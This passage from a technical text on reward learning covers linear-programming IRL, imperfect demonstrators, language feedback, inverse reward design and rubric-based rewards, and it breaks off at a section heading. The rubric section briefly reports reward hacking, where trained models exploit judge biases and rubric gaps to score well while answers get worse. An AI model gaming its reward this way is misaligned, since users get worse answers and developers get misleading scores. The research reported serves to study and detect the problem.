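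Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, that approaches the same optimum from the other side. Here the partner looks for a ceiling v(s) on the return from each state, as low as possible. Reward learning holds the demonstrator's occupancy ρ_E fixed and treats r and v as the unknowns:

- v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·v(s′) for every state s and action a
- (1 − γ)·Σ p₀(s)·v(s) = r·ρ_E

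The inequalities make v(s) an upper bound on the value achievable from state s. The equality requires the demonstrator to achieve this bound from the starting states, which makes ρ_E optimal under r. Conversely, if ρ_E is optimal, the true optimal values provide a v that satisfies both conditions.

Suppose the person starts the waiting robot on the floor and leaves it there. The equality gives v_F = 10R_F. Moving to the carpet cannot be better than staying, so 10R_F ≥ R_F + 0.9·v_C, which means v_C is at most 10R_F. The value v_C must also be at least 10R_C, the value of staying on the carpet forever, and at least R_C + 9R_F, the value of moving back to the floor. A suitable v_C exists exactly when R_F ≥ R_C. This is the same as the Ng–Russell result, but the person never had to show what they would do on the carpet.

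In practice we know neither ρ_E nor the transition probabilities exactly. Kim and colleagues estimate both from N recorded trajectories, counting how often each state-action pair occurs at each time step and discounting the counts. Because sampling error could make the exact equations exclude the true reward, Kim and colleagues allow some imbalance in the equations for ρ and let the demonstrator fall slightly short of the ceiling. The result is still a convex region with flat sides, so comparisons can be added as further linear constraints.

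They prove that, if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, the demonstrator's policy is nearly optimal under every reward in the estimated set. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(number of state-action pairs / N), so halving it takes four times as many trajectories. The method gives a reward of 0 to any pair that never occurs in the data, so a carpet cell that the person avoided gets the same reward as a piece of floor they had no reason to cross. Shared features could distinguish carpet from floor, because what the person does on one carpet cell would then affect the reward of every carpet cell.

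### Demonstrators who fall short

People often demonstrate suboptimal behaviour. Suppose the person takes the edge route because they never noticed the detour. Treating their demonstration as optimal rules out the whole rectangle, as the strong encoding did for a correction from across to edge.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace perfection with a declared limit. Demonstrator k may fall short of the best possible return by at most ε_k:

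shortfall(r, ρ_k) = (highest possible r·ρ) − r·ρ_k ≤ ε_k.

In the linear program, the equality becomes one inequality per demonstrator:

(1 − γ)·Σ p₀(s)·v(s) − r·ρ_k ≤ ε_k.

All demonstrators can share the same upper bound v, because the best possible return depends on the reward and not on who is demonstrating. Each new demonstrator therefore adds only one constraint to the program.

Like a margin between two routes, a limit on the shortfall depends on the scale of the rewards. In their theory, Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. For the delivery robot we can keep m = 1 and measure ε in moves. The edge demonstration then gives

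(3 − ε)/2 ≤ c ≤ 1 + ε and d ≥ c + 7 − ε.

| Declared ε | Range of c | Share of rectangle left | True weights allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% | no |
| ½ | 1.25 to 1.5 | 3% | no |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 12.5% | yes, on the boundary |
| 2 | 0.5 to 3 | 33% | yes |

The person's actual shortfall is 1, so any limit of at least 1 is safe.

Imperfect demonstrations can add information even when we have a perfect one. Kim and colleagues credit this result to Poiani and colleagues (2024), who showed that suboptimal demonstrators can shrink the feasible set, assuming an optimal demonstrator is also available. In room one, the detour demonstration alone leaves 44 percent of the rectangle. Adding the edge demonstration with ε = 1 leaves 8 percent, because the edge route can be that close to the best route only if the carpet isn't too bad (c ≤ 2).

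Kim and colleagues drop the optimal demonstrator. Suppose the only other demonstrator is someone who never starts the robot, and we know that this loses at most four moves' worth of reward. No route can then have a return above 4, so d ≤ 12 and d ≤ 3c + 8. Combined with the edge demonstration, this leaves 4.3 percent of the rectangle, with the true weights at a corner. Neither demonstrator took the best route, but we had to know how far each fell short of it, which is a lot to know about people whose goals we are trying to infer.

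### When another demonstrator helps

The joint feasible set is the intersection of the sets for the individual demonstrators, so it never grows. A new demonstrator with occupancy ρ′ and limit ε′ shrinks it exactly when

ε′ < the largest shortfall(r, ρ′) over all rewards r still in the set.

A new demonstration rules out rewards only if the demonstrator's shortfall under at least one remaining reward exceeds their declared limit. Suppose that, after the edge demonstration with ε = 1, we add a demonstration from someone who drives across. Their largest shortfall over the remaining rewards is 2, at c = 2. Their true shortfall is also 2, so any correct limit is at least 2, and their demonstration rules out no rewards.

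Checking this condition requires searching the whole feasible set, so Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test. Let n be the number of state-action pairs visited so far, and α the share of time the new demonstrator spends outside them. The set must shrink if ε′ < α/n. The proof uses a reward of 1/n for every visited pair and 0 for the rest. Under this reward, all the earlier demonstrators are optimal, but the new one loses α/n.

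The test is very hard to pass. If earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the new one spends 20 percent of their time on other pairs, ε′ must be below 0.004. A limit of 0.1 could pass only if the earlier demonstrators had visited fewer than ten pairs. The limits are this strict partly because the rewards add up to 1, so the average reward is tiny. A demonstrator who fails the test may still shrink the set.

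### Recovering what an optimal demonstrator would have shown

A smaller set isn't necessarily useful, so Kim and colleagues also ask how close it comes to the set that an optimal demonstrator would have given. Write ρ\* for the occupancy of the truly optimal policy, which nobody demonstrated. They measure the mismatch by

Gap = the largest shortfall(r, ρ\*) over all rewards r in the joint feasible set.

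If the gap is 0, the truly optimal policy is optimal under every remaining reward, though other policies may tie with it. In room one, the edge driver and the idle colleague leave a gap of 1. At c = 1, for example, the across route beats the detour by one move.

Kim and colleagues prove two upper bounds on the gap. Both assume that the declared limits are true, meaning that they don't exclude any of the rewards we want to recover. One bound depends on closeness to the optimal policy:

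Gap ≤ min (‖ρ − ρ\*‖₁ + ε).

The minimum is taken over all weighted averages of the demonstrators, where ρ is the average of their occupancies and ε is the average of their limits, with the same weights. The distance ‖ρ − ρ\*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences over all state-action pairs. The proof first shows that a weighted average of the demonstrators falls short by at most ε. It then shows that moving from ρ to ρ\* changes the return by at most ‖ρ − ρ\*‖₁, because no reward is greater than 1.

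For instance, if one demonstrator has a limit of 0.02 and an occupancy that matches the optimal one except for 5 percent of the time, the distance is 0.1 and the gap is at most 0.12. If only one policy is optimal, averaging over demonstrators gives a small bound only when at least one of them is nearly optimal. This is because the optimal occupancy is then a corner of the set of possible occupancies, and an average can be close to a corner only if some of the demonstrators are close to it.

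The other bound depends on coverage and needs no such person. Call a reward r̃ bad if the truly optimal policy falls short by more than δ under it. For every bad reward there must be a demonstrator k and a reward r′ under which ρ\* is optimal, such that:

- shortfall(r′, ρ_k) is between ε_k − δ and ε_k
- (r̃ − r′)·(ρ\* − ρ_k) > 0

Under the first condition, demonstrator k is almost as bad as their limit allows when r′ is the reward. The second means that changing the reward from r′ to r̃ increases the lead of the optimal policy over demonstrator k. If both conditions hold, the gap is at most δ. The proof splits the demonstrator's shortfall under the bad reward into three parts:

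shortfall(r̃, ρ_k) = shortfall(r̃, ρ\*) + (r̃ − r′)·(ρ\* − ρ_k) + shortfall(r′, ρ_k).

The three parts are greater than δ, greater than 0, and at least ε_k − δ. Their sum is greater than ε_k, so demonstrator k's constraint excludes r̃.

A finite number of suitable demonstrators is enough to exclude all the bad rewards. But the limits on how far each demonstrator can fall short must be tight as well as correct. If a demonstrator's limit is 0.5 but they never fall short by more than 0.1 under the rewards we want to keep, their constraint has at least 0.4 of slack, and the theorem can use them only when δ is at least 0.4.

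### Why frequency can mislead

The usual alternative is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that demonstrators choose actions by the Boltzmann rule, each with their own β, and finds the single reward that makes their combined behaviour most probable. A common action then tends to get a high reward, even if it is common only because many people make the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues prove that the most probable reward can be badly wrong, using a choice between one right and one wrong action. Suppose one good demonstrator picks the right action 95 percent of the time and five bad ones always pick the wrong action. Even with β = 5 for the good demonstrator and β = 1 for the others, the most probable reward favours the wrong action. In the feasible-set method, the bad demonstrators have a limit of 1, the largest possible shortfall, so their constraints exclude no rewards.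 The good demonstrator's limit of 0.05 leaves only rewards under which the wrong action is better by at most about 0.05.

They construct a similar failure for methods that learn from ranked demonstrations. I find this example less convincing, because its rankings compare the best demonstrator and the mediocre ones only with the worst. Comparing the best with the mediocre ones would supply the missing information.

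### Experiments with portals and tools

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that can teleport the agent to another cell. The optimal policy takes the right action at every portal entrance. Each simulated demonstrator knew only some of the portals and otherwise took the best route without portals. In one version, demonstrator k knew portals 1 to k, so the last one was optimal. In the other, demonstrator k knew only portal k, so adding demonstrators improved coverage but not quality.

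Each demonstrator provided 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The researchers set ε = 0.1 for all demonstrators, and β = 1 for all of them in the maximum-entropy method. They picked the feasible reward that most favoured the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| What demonstrator k knew | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
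|---|---|---|---|
| portals 1 to k | feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| portals 1 to k | maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| only portal k | feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| only portal k | maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most interesting because no demonstrator in that version was close to optimal. The feasible-set method still combined what the 20 people knew, while the maximum-entropy method hardly improved. Its change from 0.564 to 0.550 may well be chance, since the two versions' results with one demonstrator differ by 0.03 to 0.04 even though the set-up is the same.

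A reward that is the same everywhere would get a perfect score of 0 on this measure, since every policy is optimal under it. Choosing a reward that separates the demonstrators from the baseline should prevent this, but the scores don't measure how well an agent trained on the learned reward would behave.

The other experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The tasks were arithmetic questions that take one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of every other tool's name. When all five demonstrators were included, only one of the five versions of any line was correct.

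For a model this large, the researchers replaced the hard constraints with penalties. They trained the network to predict the optimal advantage A\*(s, a), which is how much worse an action is than the best one available and is therefore never above 0. A demonstrator's shortfall is the average of −A\* over the pairs they visit:

shortfall(r, ρ_k) = −Σ ρ_k(s, a)·A\*(s, a).

Training penalises a predicted shortfall above ε_k and any advantage above 0. It also increases the difference between the demonstrators' answers and a baseline answer in which every tool's name is "unknown".

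The researchers then checked how often the trained model gave the correct answer a higher score than an answer with one wrong tool. Its average win rate was 0.702, compared with 0.323 for maximum entropy and 0.5 for guessing. It rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five.

Some of this advantage may come from the baseline answer, which marks "unknown" as bad. The maximum-entropy method didn't get this information, and giving both methods the same baseline would show how much the ε constraints contribute. The demonstrators' mistakes were also unusually regular, since each person was always right about one tool and wrote the same placeholder for the rest. Real people's mistakes overlap, and when everyone makes the same mistake, there is no correct example to learn from.

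### Where does ε come from?

The method needs an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be available. We could calculate the shortfall if we knew the true reward, but then we wouldn't need demonstrations. An analyst may still be able to give a rough limit in familiar units, such as that a practised driver never wastes more than the equivalent of two moves. This is much harder when the rewards have been scaled to add up to 1 over thousands of state-action pairs.

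If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them. The analyst starts with generous values and gradually reduces them while watching constraint violations and performance on validation data. Both experiments used ε = 0.1 throughout, so they don't show how well this tuning works or how much a poor choice of limits would hurt.

Constraint violations alone are a poor guide to choosing ε. With the edge demonstration, the feasible set stays non-empty until ε falls below 1/3, but it excludes the true weights at any ε below 1. An analyst who reduced ε as far as possible without making the constraints contradictory would get c = 4/3, when the true value is 2. The validation data therefore need separate evidence of what the person wants, such as comparisons that the analyst didn't use for training. Comparing edge with detour would be enough here if the person also said how strongly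 they prefer detour. They prefer it by a full move, but at c = 4/3 the difference would be only a third of a move.

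## Descriptions, instructions and hand-written rewards

Demonstrations and corrections are about particular routes. A person can also say something about the carpet itself, which applies in every room that has one. If the reward is linear, the statement constrains the weights directly, so nobody has to find two routes that show the right trade-off.

| Statement | Constraint | Rectangle left (m = 1) |
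|---|---|---|
| "A carpet cell costs two moves" | c = 2m | a vertical line |
| "It costs two moves, give or take half a move" | 1.5m ≤ c ≤ 2.5m | 20% |
| "A carpet cell is worse than a move" | c ≥ m | 80% |
| "Carpet is bad" | c ≥ 0 | 100% |
| "The colour of the walls doesn't matter" | weight of wall colour = 0 | 100%, with one unknown fewer |

The first statement is an equality, like a rating, but it makes fewer assumptions. It still holds if we double all the weights, so the person doesn't have to share the robot's zero or its unit. But they must know their own exchange rate between carpet and moves, and mean the same thing by "costs" as the analyst does. Entering a carpet cell also takes a move, so the whole step costs c + m, or 3 under the true weights. If the person says "three moves" and means the whole step, the right constraint is c + m = 3m. If the analyst writes c = 3m, a robot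 at the second starting spot from the demonstrations will choose the bare floor, although the person would rather it crossed the carpet.

Statements that rank features, such as "carpet is worse than floor", have the same ambiguity. The feature preferences of Metz and colleagues compare state-action pairs that have one set of features with pairs that have another. Read this way, the statement compares a step on bare floor with a step on carpet and gives −m ≥ −c − m, or c ≥ 0, which constrains only the sign of c. If the statement compares the weights themselves, it gives c ≥ m, the same constraint as a preference for detour over edge.

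Calling a feature irrelevant is very useful when there are many features. Comparisons can narrow a weight to a small range around zero, but this statement sets it to exactly zero, which leaves one fewer unknown. The statement is also easy to take too literally, because people who say that time doesn't matter often mean that there's no hurry today. If it's encoded as a constraint, the weight on time, m, is 0, and a robot that wanders around for an hour before delivering does as well as one that takes the detour.

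### One value for many states

"A carpet cell costs two moves" can mean that every carpet cell costs two moves, or only that carpet cells cost two moves on average. The robot's formula gives all carpet cells the same cost, so both readings give c = 2m. The two readings give different constraints when the reward isn't linear in the listed features, for example when a neural network scores each state.

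Suppose the penalty for entering a carpet cell is the square of the carpet's thickness. The across route enters three cells with thicknesses of 1, 1 and 2, so the penalties are 1, 1 and 4. The average penalty is 2, so across still has a true return of 2. The edge route enters only the thick cell and has a return of 12 − 4 − 7 = 1.

- **Every member:** each cell costs 2. This excludes the true reward and gives edge a return of 3, so the robot prefers edge to across when it should prefer across.
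- **Average only:** the three costs add up to 6. This keeps the true reward and correctly gives across a return of 2. But if costs can't be negative, the return of edge could be anything from −1 to 5.

In their simulations, Metz and colleagues instead assign a cluster's average reward to its mean state. Here the mean thickness is 4/3, and a cell of that thickness has a cost of about 1.8, but the label gives it a cost of 2. The label would be exact if the cost were proportional to thickness. With the squared cost, the error equals the variance of the thickness within the cluster, so it is small when the cells have similar thicknesses.

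The same choice arises for preferences between groups. Suppose every doormat cell has a penalty of 1.5. "Carpet is worse than doormat" is true if it compares averages, but false if it means every carpet cell is worse than every doormat cell.

### What an instruction stands for

An instruction such as "keep off the carpet" rarely picks out a single route. Jeon and colleagues write G(λ) for the set of trajectories consistent with a sentence λ. Their constraint for the sentence λ\* that the person chose is

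average return over G(λ\*) ≥ average return over G(λ), for every other sentence λ the person could have used.

Under a purely literal reading, only G(λ\*) matters, so a robot that never moves complies with "Do not go into the water". Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who wanted this would have told the robot to do nothing. Linguists call this inference pragmatic, and it follows from the constraint because the choice set includes the sentences that the person didn't use. In room one, the two routes that avoid the carpet are detour and stay, and the results depend on both the grounding and the alternatives.

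| "Keep off the carpet" stands for | Alternative sentence | Constraint | True weights allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| detour or stay | "Stay where you are" | d ≥ 8m | yes |
| detour or stay | "Deliver the parcel" | 3d ≤ 8c + 14m | no |
| detour | "Deliver the parcel" | 4c ≥ 5m | yes |

The first row shows the pragmatic inference that the person must want the parcel delivered, because they didn't tell the robot to stay. The second row fails because stay makes up half of the grounding. Under the true weights, detour and stay average 2, while the three routes that deliver average 3, so under the model the person should have said "deliver the parcel". The problem would be worse in a real room, where most ways to avoid the carpet are aimless wandering. The third row avoids this problem by assuming that the person took the delivery for granted. Jeon and colleagues make the same assumption in their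 own example of a robot that has to get around a rug.

### Regressing sentiment on features

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let people say whatever they liked. Their method extracts two things from each comment: a number ζ for how positive it is, and a vector f of the features it is about. It then fits the weights by linear regression:

ζ = w·f + noise.

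What goes into f depends on the type of comment:

- evaluative ("good job"): the features of what the learner just did
- imperative ("you should have gone to the living room"): the features of the recommended behaviour
- descriptive ("I don't like seeing you in the kitchen"): the features the person mentioned

Each comment is thus a soft equality. Apart from a rescaling of f, "good job" after the detour gives d − 8m ≈ ζ, and "I hate it when you drive on the carpet" gives −c ≈ ζ. To get ζ, software built to score the tone of social media posts rates the comment from −1 to 1, and the score is multiplied by 30. The method therefore has all the problems of rating scales. For example, someone who gushes appears to have larger weights than someone who mutters "fine".

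To collect comments, the researchers paired 208 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One person in each pair had eight seconds to steer a robot and pick up coloured shapes without knowing their values. The other could see the values, which ranged from −10 to 10, and then sent a message. Over ten rounds, the 104 pairs produced 1,040 messages. Evaluative comments appeared in 63 percent of rounds, descriptive ones in 34 percent and imperative ones in 6 percent. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move on to praise as the learner improved.

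Another 148 people then taught one of three artificial learners. The table shows the average score as a percentage of the highest possible.

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| literal regression | 34.7 |
| neural network trained on the earlier comments | 35.0 |
| regression with pragmatic rules | 42.8 |
| human learners, from the first experiment | 44.3 |

The human learners had an advantage because they could see their score. But some of them ignored their teachers, so 44.3 isn't a very demanding target.

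The pragmatic learner used two extra rules. It treated comments with no clear tone as praise, since "pink circles" usually meant "get the pink circles". After each comment, it also lowered the weights of all features the teacher hadn't mentioned. When the learners received only descriptive comments from the first experiment, these rules raised the score from 40.6 to 58.2. The rules suit a game in which people mostly name the objects worth collecting, but the first rule would make the delivery robot interpret a warning shout of "carpet!" as praise for the carpet.

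### When to instruct and when to describe

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares instructions with descriptions in a mushroom-picking task. Each mushroom has one of three colours and one of three textures, and its reward is the sum of a weight for its colour and a weight for its texture. An instruction names one of the nine kinds of mushroom to pick. A description gives the value of one weight, such as −2 for blue, which is an equality constraint that rules out every other value for that weight.

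The better choice depends on how long the listener will act alone. If the listener makes H choices after hearing the advice, the advice is worth

(1/H)·(reward now) + (1 − 1/H)·(expected reward in a later patch).

When the horizon H is 1, only the present patch counts, so an instruction naming its best mushroom is ideal. That instruction is useless in patches without that mushroom, and later patches make up three quarters of the value when H = 4. In simulations over all 84 possible patches of three mushrooms, instructions did better at short horizons and descriptions did better at longer ones.

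The delivery robot example shows the same difference. The instruction "Take the detour" is enough for one trip in room one, but it only tells the robot that c is above 4/3. That doesn't settle whether the robot should cross two carpet cells to save five moves from the second starting spot. The description "A carpet cell costs two moves" does settle it, but not whether the parcel is worth the trip at all.

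In the experiment, 99 people each advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 pieces of advice. They saw the patch the tourist would visit first and knew that zero, one or three unknown patches would follow. They mostly gave instructions when the first patch was the only one and descriptions otherwise, and 96 of the 99 used both.

The researchers then measured the average reward that different listeners would earn in new patches after one piece of advice. The literal listener earned 0.79. Listeners that inferred which weights would have led the person to choose this advice earned more. They use the choice recipe again, which requires an assumption about the horizon the person had in mind. Of the two fixed horizons tested, 1 and 4, one gave a reward of 0.83 and the other 0.91. Knowing the true horizon gave 0.93, and inferring it from the advice gave 0.94. The horizon can be inferred because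 an instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking only about the present patch.

These gains came mainly from instructions. A true description is close to a complete constraint. Speakers who cared only about the listener's reward would often exaggerate, calling spots worth +2 when they are worth +1, but participants regularly chose the true value. That supports encoding descriptions as equalities. However, the experimenters had taught participants the values and given them a menu of numbers, while people who own a carpet have to work out its weight in the reward function themselves.

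### A reward function as evidence

If an engineer writes a complete reward function and we take it literally, it fixes the weight of every feature. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as a proxy and assume only that she chose one that produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. As a constraint, this means that the behaviour her proxy produces there must have at least as high an expected true return as the behaviour any other proxy would have produced.

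Suppose she tests the delivery robot in room one and writes d = 10, c = 3 and m = 1. The robot takes the detour, so she is satisfied. Other proxies in the rectangle would have made it take the across route or stay, so her choice implies 3c ≥ 4m and d ≥ 8m. These constraints give the same 44 percent region as before, which includes the true weights. If the robot took c = 3 and d = 10 literally, it would go the long way round from the second starting spot.

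The weaker reading matters most for things that the engineer never considered. Suppose a new room has wet paint, with an unknown penalty p per cell. Room one had no paint, so p doesn't appear in any of the constraints and could have any value. The robot can deliver in five moves through one cell of paint, or in eight moves over dry floor. The literal proxy has no term for paint, so a robot that optimizes it drives through the paint. A robot that considers the worst feasible reward for each route stays on dry floor, as long as p could be more than 3m.

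To use this constraint, the analyst must know the engineer's options as well as her choice. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the proxy she chose, the set of proxies she could have chosen, and the robot's behavior under each are known. If every proxy she considered leads to the detour, the analyst learns nothing from her choice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann version of this constraint. Normalising its probabilities takes a lot of computation because it requires planning a route for every possible proxy, so they try two approximations. The first samples a limited number of proxies. The second treats the robot's behaviour under the proxy as if it were β demonstrations and applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, so more trust in the engineer means more imaginary demonstrations.

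They tested both in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot should reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. Test maps also had 5 percent lava. The outcome was how often the robot entered lava, in four versions of the task:

- The robot had a feature for lava, but the training map gave no information about its weight.
- Two sensors agreed about terrain in training, but in the test lava looked like the target to one of them.
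- The robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements per cell. The proxy came from a regression on 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target.
- The robot again had only raw measurements, and the proxy scored the output of a classifier that knew only the three familiar terrains.

The robot planned for the worst case among rewards sampled from its posterior distribution. In the first two versions, it entered lava less often than a robot that followed the proxy literally. It did about as well in the third, even though neither the designer nor the robot had any concept of lava. It could still avoid lava because lava produced unusual measurements, and rewards that penalise such measurements fitted the training behaviour as well as the proxy did. The fourth version was much harder for every method because the classifier often labelled at least one lava cell as a target before the robot could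 notice anything unusual.

The designers in these tests were simulated, and in the first two versions the software picked proxies at random. Real designers may make more systematic mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst case will avoid unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as a pot of gold. The robot also needs a reference point for judging which outcome is worst. If the starting position has a fixed value of zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. Comparing routes with the average behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

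### Rubrics and principles

Developers of language models now often list criteria for a good answer and have another model, the judge, check answers against the list. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call such a list a rubric. They describe a constitution, a set of principles for all prompts, as a prior distribution over criteria. The rectangle in the robot example is similar because it limits the weights before any feedback arrives. In Constitutional AI, the method that introduced such principles, a model uses them to critique answers and to produce preferences between them. As constraints, these preferences are ordinary comparisons, except that the model decides which answer is better by interpreting the principle.

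Rubrics often give values. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ·cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. This is a linear reward with criteria as features, and each weight is an equality. They set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With these numbers, an answer that meets one important and one optional criterion scores as much as an answer that meets one essential criterion. Two important criteria outweigh an essential one, which is hardly what "essential" means. An inequality would express the word better, by requiring the essential weight to be larger than all the optional ones combined.

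Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one mark out of ten. The rubric then serves as advice for a rater, and the constraint is the rating equality r(x, y) = v. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors. The model scored 35.9 percent when trained with rubrics that a stronger model had derived from reference answers, and 34.8 percent with human-written ones. When trained on marks given without a rubric, it scored 23.9 percent, or 31.7 percent if the judge could see a reference answer.

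Other methods use written criteria to state an order, a veto or a sign.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) uses written rules to rank several answers to a prompt, then fits the weights of the criteria to that ranking, so nobody has to guess them. The training loss is zero only if each better answer scores at least 1 higher than each worse one, so every such pair gives an inequality with a margin.

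**Veto.** *V-Rubrics* (2026) adds up the positive criteria but removes all credit if the answer falls into a pitfall. For the robot, a veto on carpet would mean that crossing one carpet cell cancels the value of the delivery (c ≥ d), but the true c is far below d. A veto makes more sense for a fabricated fact than for a matter of degree.

**Sign.** Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat each criterion as evidence of one underlying quality. They assume only that better answers are more likely to meet each criterion, and they estimate how informative each one is. Their method scored an average of 1.7 points higher than a standard training algorithm over four benchmarks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on the hard criteria of two of them. Assuming a single quality won't suit every task. Among the three routes that deliver in room one, those with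 less carpet always take more moves, so "short" and "off the carpet" can't both be evidence of the same quality.

All these encodings have a grounding problem because they depend on the judge to decide whether an answer meets a criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", where judges give high scores for a criterion even though the answer lacks the required information. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases to study how models learn to exploit them.

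Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward the wrong answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of three frontier models compared a medical model before and after rubric training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it didn't. The panel's overall impression can also be wrong, but a reversal this large suggests that the rubric left out a lot. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a milder imbalance. After training on rubric scores, a model met every criterion on 30 of 81 test prompts, up from 21, but style and format improved the most and some factual criteria remained unmet.

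A rubric with a missing criterion is like a reward function that mentions grass and dirt but not lava. Inverse reward design would treat the rubric as evidence about the kinds of answers its writers had in mind, but training can produce very different answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer further questions about unfamiliar terrain. Similarly, a developer could ask the rubric's writers further questions when a model starts to produce a new kind of high-scoring answer.

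## Combining the constraints and choosing one reward

People usually give more than one kind of feedback. Suppose the person in room one drives the robot along the detour, redirects it from across to edge on another day, says that a carpet cell is as bad as two moves (give or take half a move), and gives detour, edge and stay the marks 9, 8 and 5. All four pieces of feedback constrain the same three weights, so we can combine them as follows.

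1. **Use common units.** The first three items are already inequalities in d, c and m. The marks have their own zero and unit, but we can eliminate both if the steps on the scale are equal. Detour leads stay by four marks and edge by one, so d − 8m = 4(c − m), or d = 4c + 4m.
2. **Fix the scale.** As before, m = 1, with c from 0 to 5 and d from 0 to 20.
3. **Intersect the constraints.** The demonstration gives c ≥ 4/3 and d ≥ 8, the correction gives c ≥ 1.5, the description gives 1.5 ≤ c ≤ 2.5, and the marks give d = 4c + 4. Only a line segment remains, from c = 1.5 and d = 10 to c = 2.5 and d = 14.
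4. **Check that something is left.** A linear program can look for the point that satisfies all the inequalities by the largest amount. If even that amount is negative, the constraints contradict each other.
5. **Choose a reward, or keep the whole set.**

Sometimes choosing one reward is unnecessary. In room two, the robot can cross one carpet cell and deliver in five moves, or take a detour over bare floor and deliver in eight. Crossing is better whenever c is below 3m. This holds for every reward on the segment, so the robot should cross regardless of which one is true.

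Many constraints are redundant. For example, the correction adds nothing once we have the description. We can test whether an inequality is redundant by minimising its left side subject to all the others and checking whether it still holds. In one experiment, Arenz and Neumann gave their algorithm 10,000 comparisons between random trajectories, and only about 60 of them affected the solution.

It also helps to know how large a region of weights still satisfies the constraints. Solving two linear programs per weight gives its lowest and highest feasible values. Larian and colleagues measure the whole region by counting the points on a dense grid of possible weights that satisfy every constraint. Even with all the optimal demonstrations for a layout, the remaining region was a thin wedge for some layouts and much larger for others.

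The robot arm with 1,371 candidate weight vectors is another example of the grid approach. The hand-written reward gave its three features equal weight. The improved trajectory removed candidates under which the robot would give up a lot of efficiency to stay close to the table, and the comparison removed most of the rest. The surviving candidates all produced the same motion, so the robot could use any of them. A grid this fine is practical only for a few weights, since with ten it would need hundreds of billions of points.

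### The reward that satisfies everything

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every comparison, correction, stop and optimal demonstration, and even equalities such as c = 2m. Only constraints with a nonzero constant term, such as d − 8m = 4, can rule it out. A solver that looks for any feasible reward may well return the zero reward, under which all of a robot's possible behaviours score equally.

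Replacing ≥ with > doesn't help much. The weights (0.0012, 0.0002, 0.0001) satisfy every strict comparison that (12, 2, 1) satisfies, and a solver can't reliably tell much smaller weights from zero. There are three common remedies.

**Normalisation.** Setting m = 1 excludes the zero reward, as does requiring the weights to have length 1. But excluding the zero reward may not be enough if every state-action pair has its own reward. Kim and colleagues, in their work on imperfect demonstrators, make the rewards add up to 1, which still allows every pair to have the same reward. If the task never ends and γ = 0.95, a constant reward k gives every policy the same return, 20k. Only bounding the rewards, for example between −1 and 1, is weaker still because it allows them all to be zero.

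**Margins.** Once the reward's scale is fixed, we can require a preferred trajectory to score at least δ higher than the alternative. Kim and colleagues suggest using such margins to encode known differences in performance between demonstrators. The margin has to be realistic, though. Requiring detour to score two moves higher than edge gives c ≥ 3, which excludes the true weights.

**A baseline to beat.** Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, suggest choosing the feasible reward that most favours the expert over a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. The later work by Kim and colleagues does the same with the average of several demonstrators:

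maximise r·(ρ_average − ρ_baseline) over all feasible r.

For a language model, the baseline can be the model before fine-tuning. A constant reward gives a difference of zero, so it is not optimal when a feasible reward separates the demonstrators from the baseline.

This objective tends to favor extreme rewards. Suppose the person demonstrates the detour, and the baseline picks one of the four routes in room one at random. The detour's average lead is d/4 + c − 13m/4, which is largest within the rectangle at c = 5 and d = 20, the most extreme feasible corner. A linear objective on a region with flat sides always has a best point at a corner, so the result can depend heavily on limits that the analyst chose for convenience.

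Kim and colleagues also propose a penalty that favors rewards under which actions no demonstrator took are strictly worse than the best action. This rules out a constant reward, but it assumes that at least one demonstrator took each good action. If everyone drives along the edge because nobody has noticed the detour, the penalty discourages choosing the true reward.

### Ways to choose from the region

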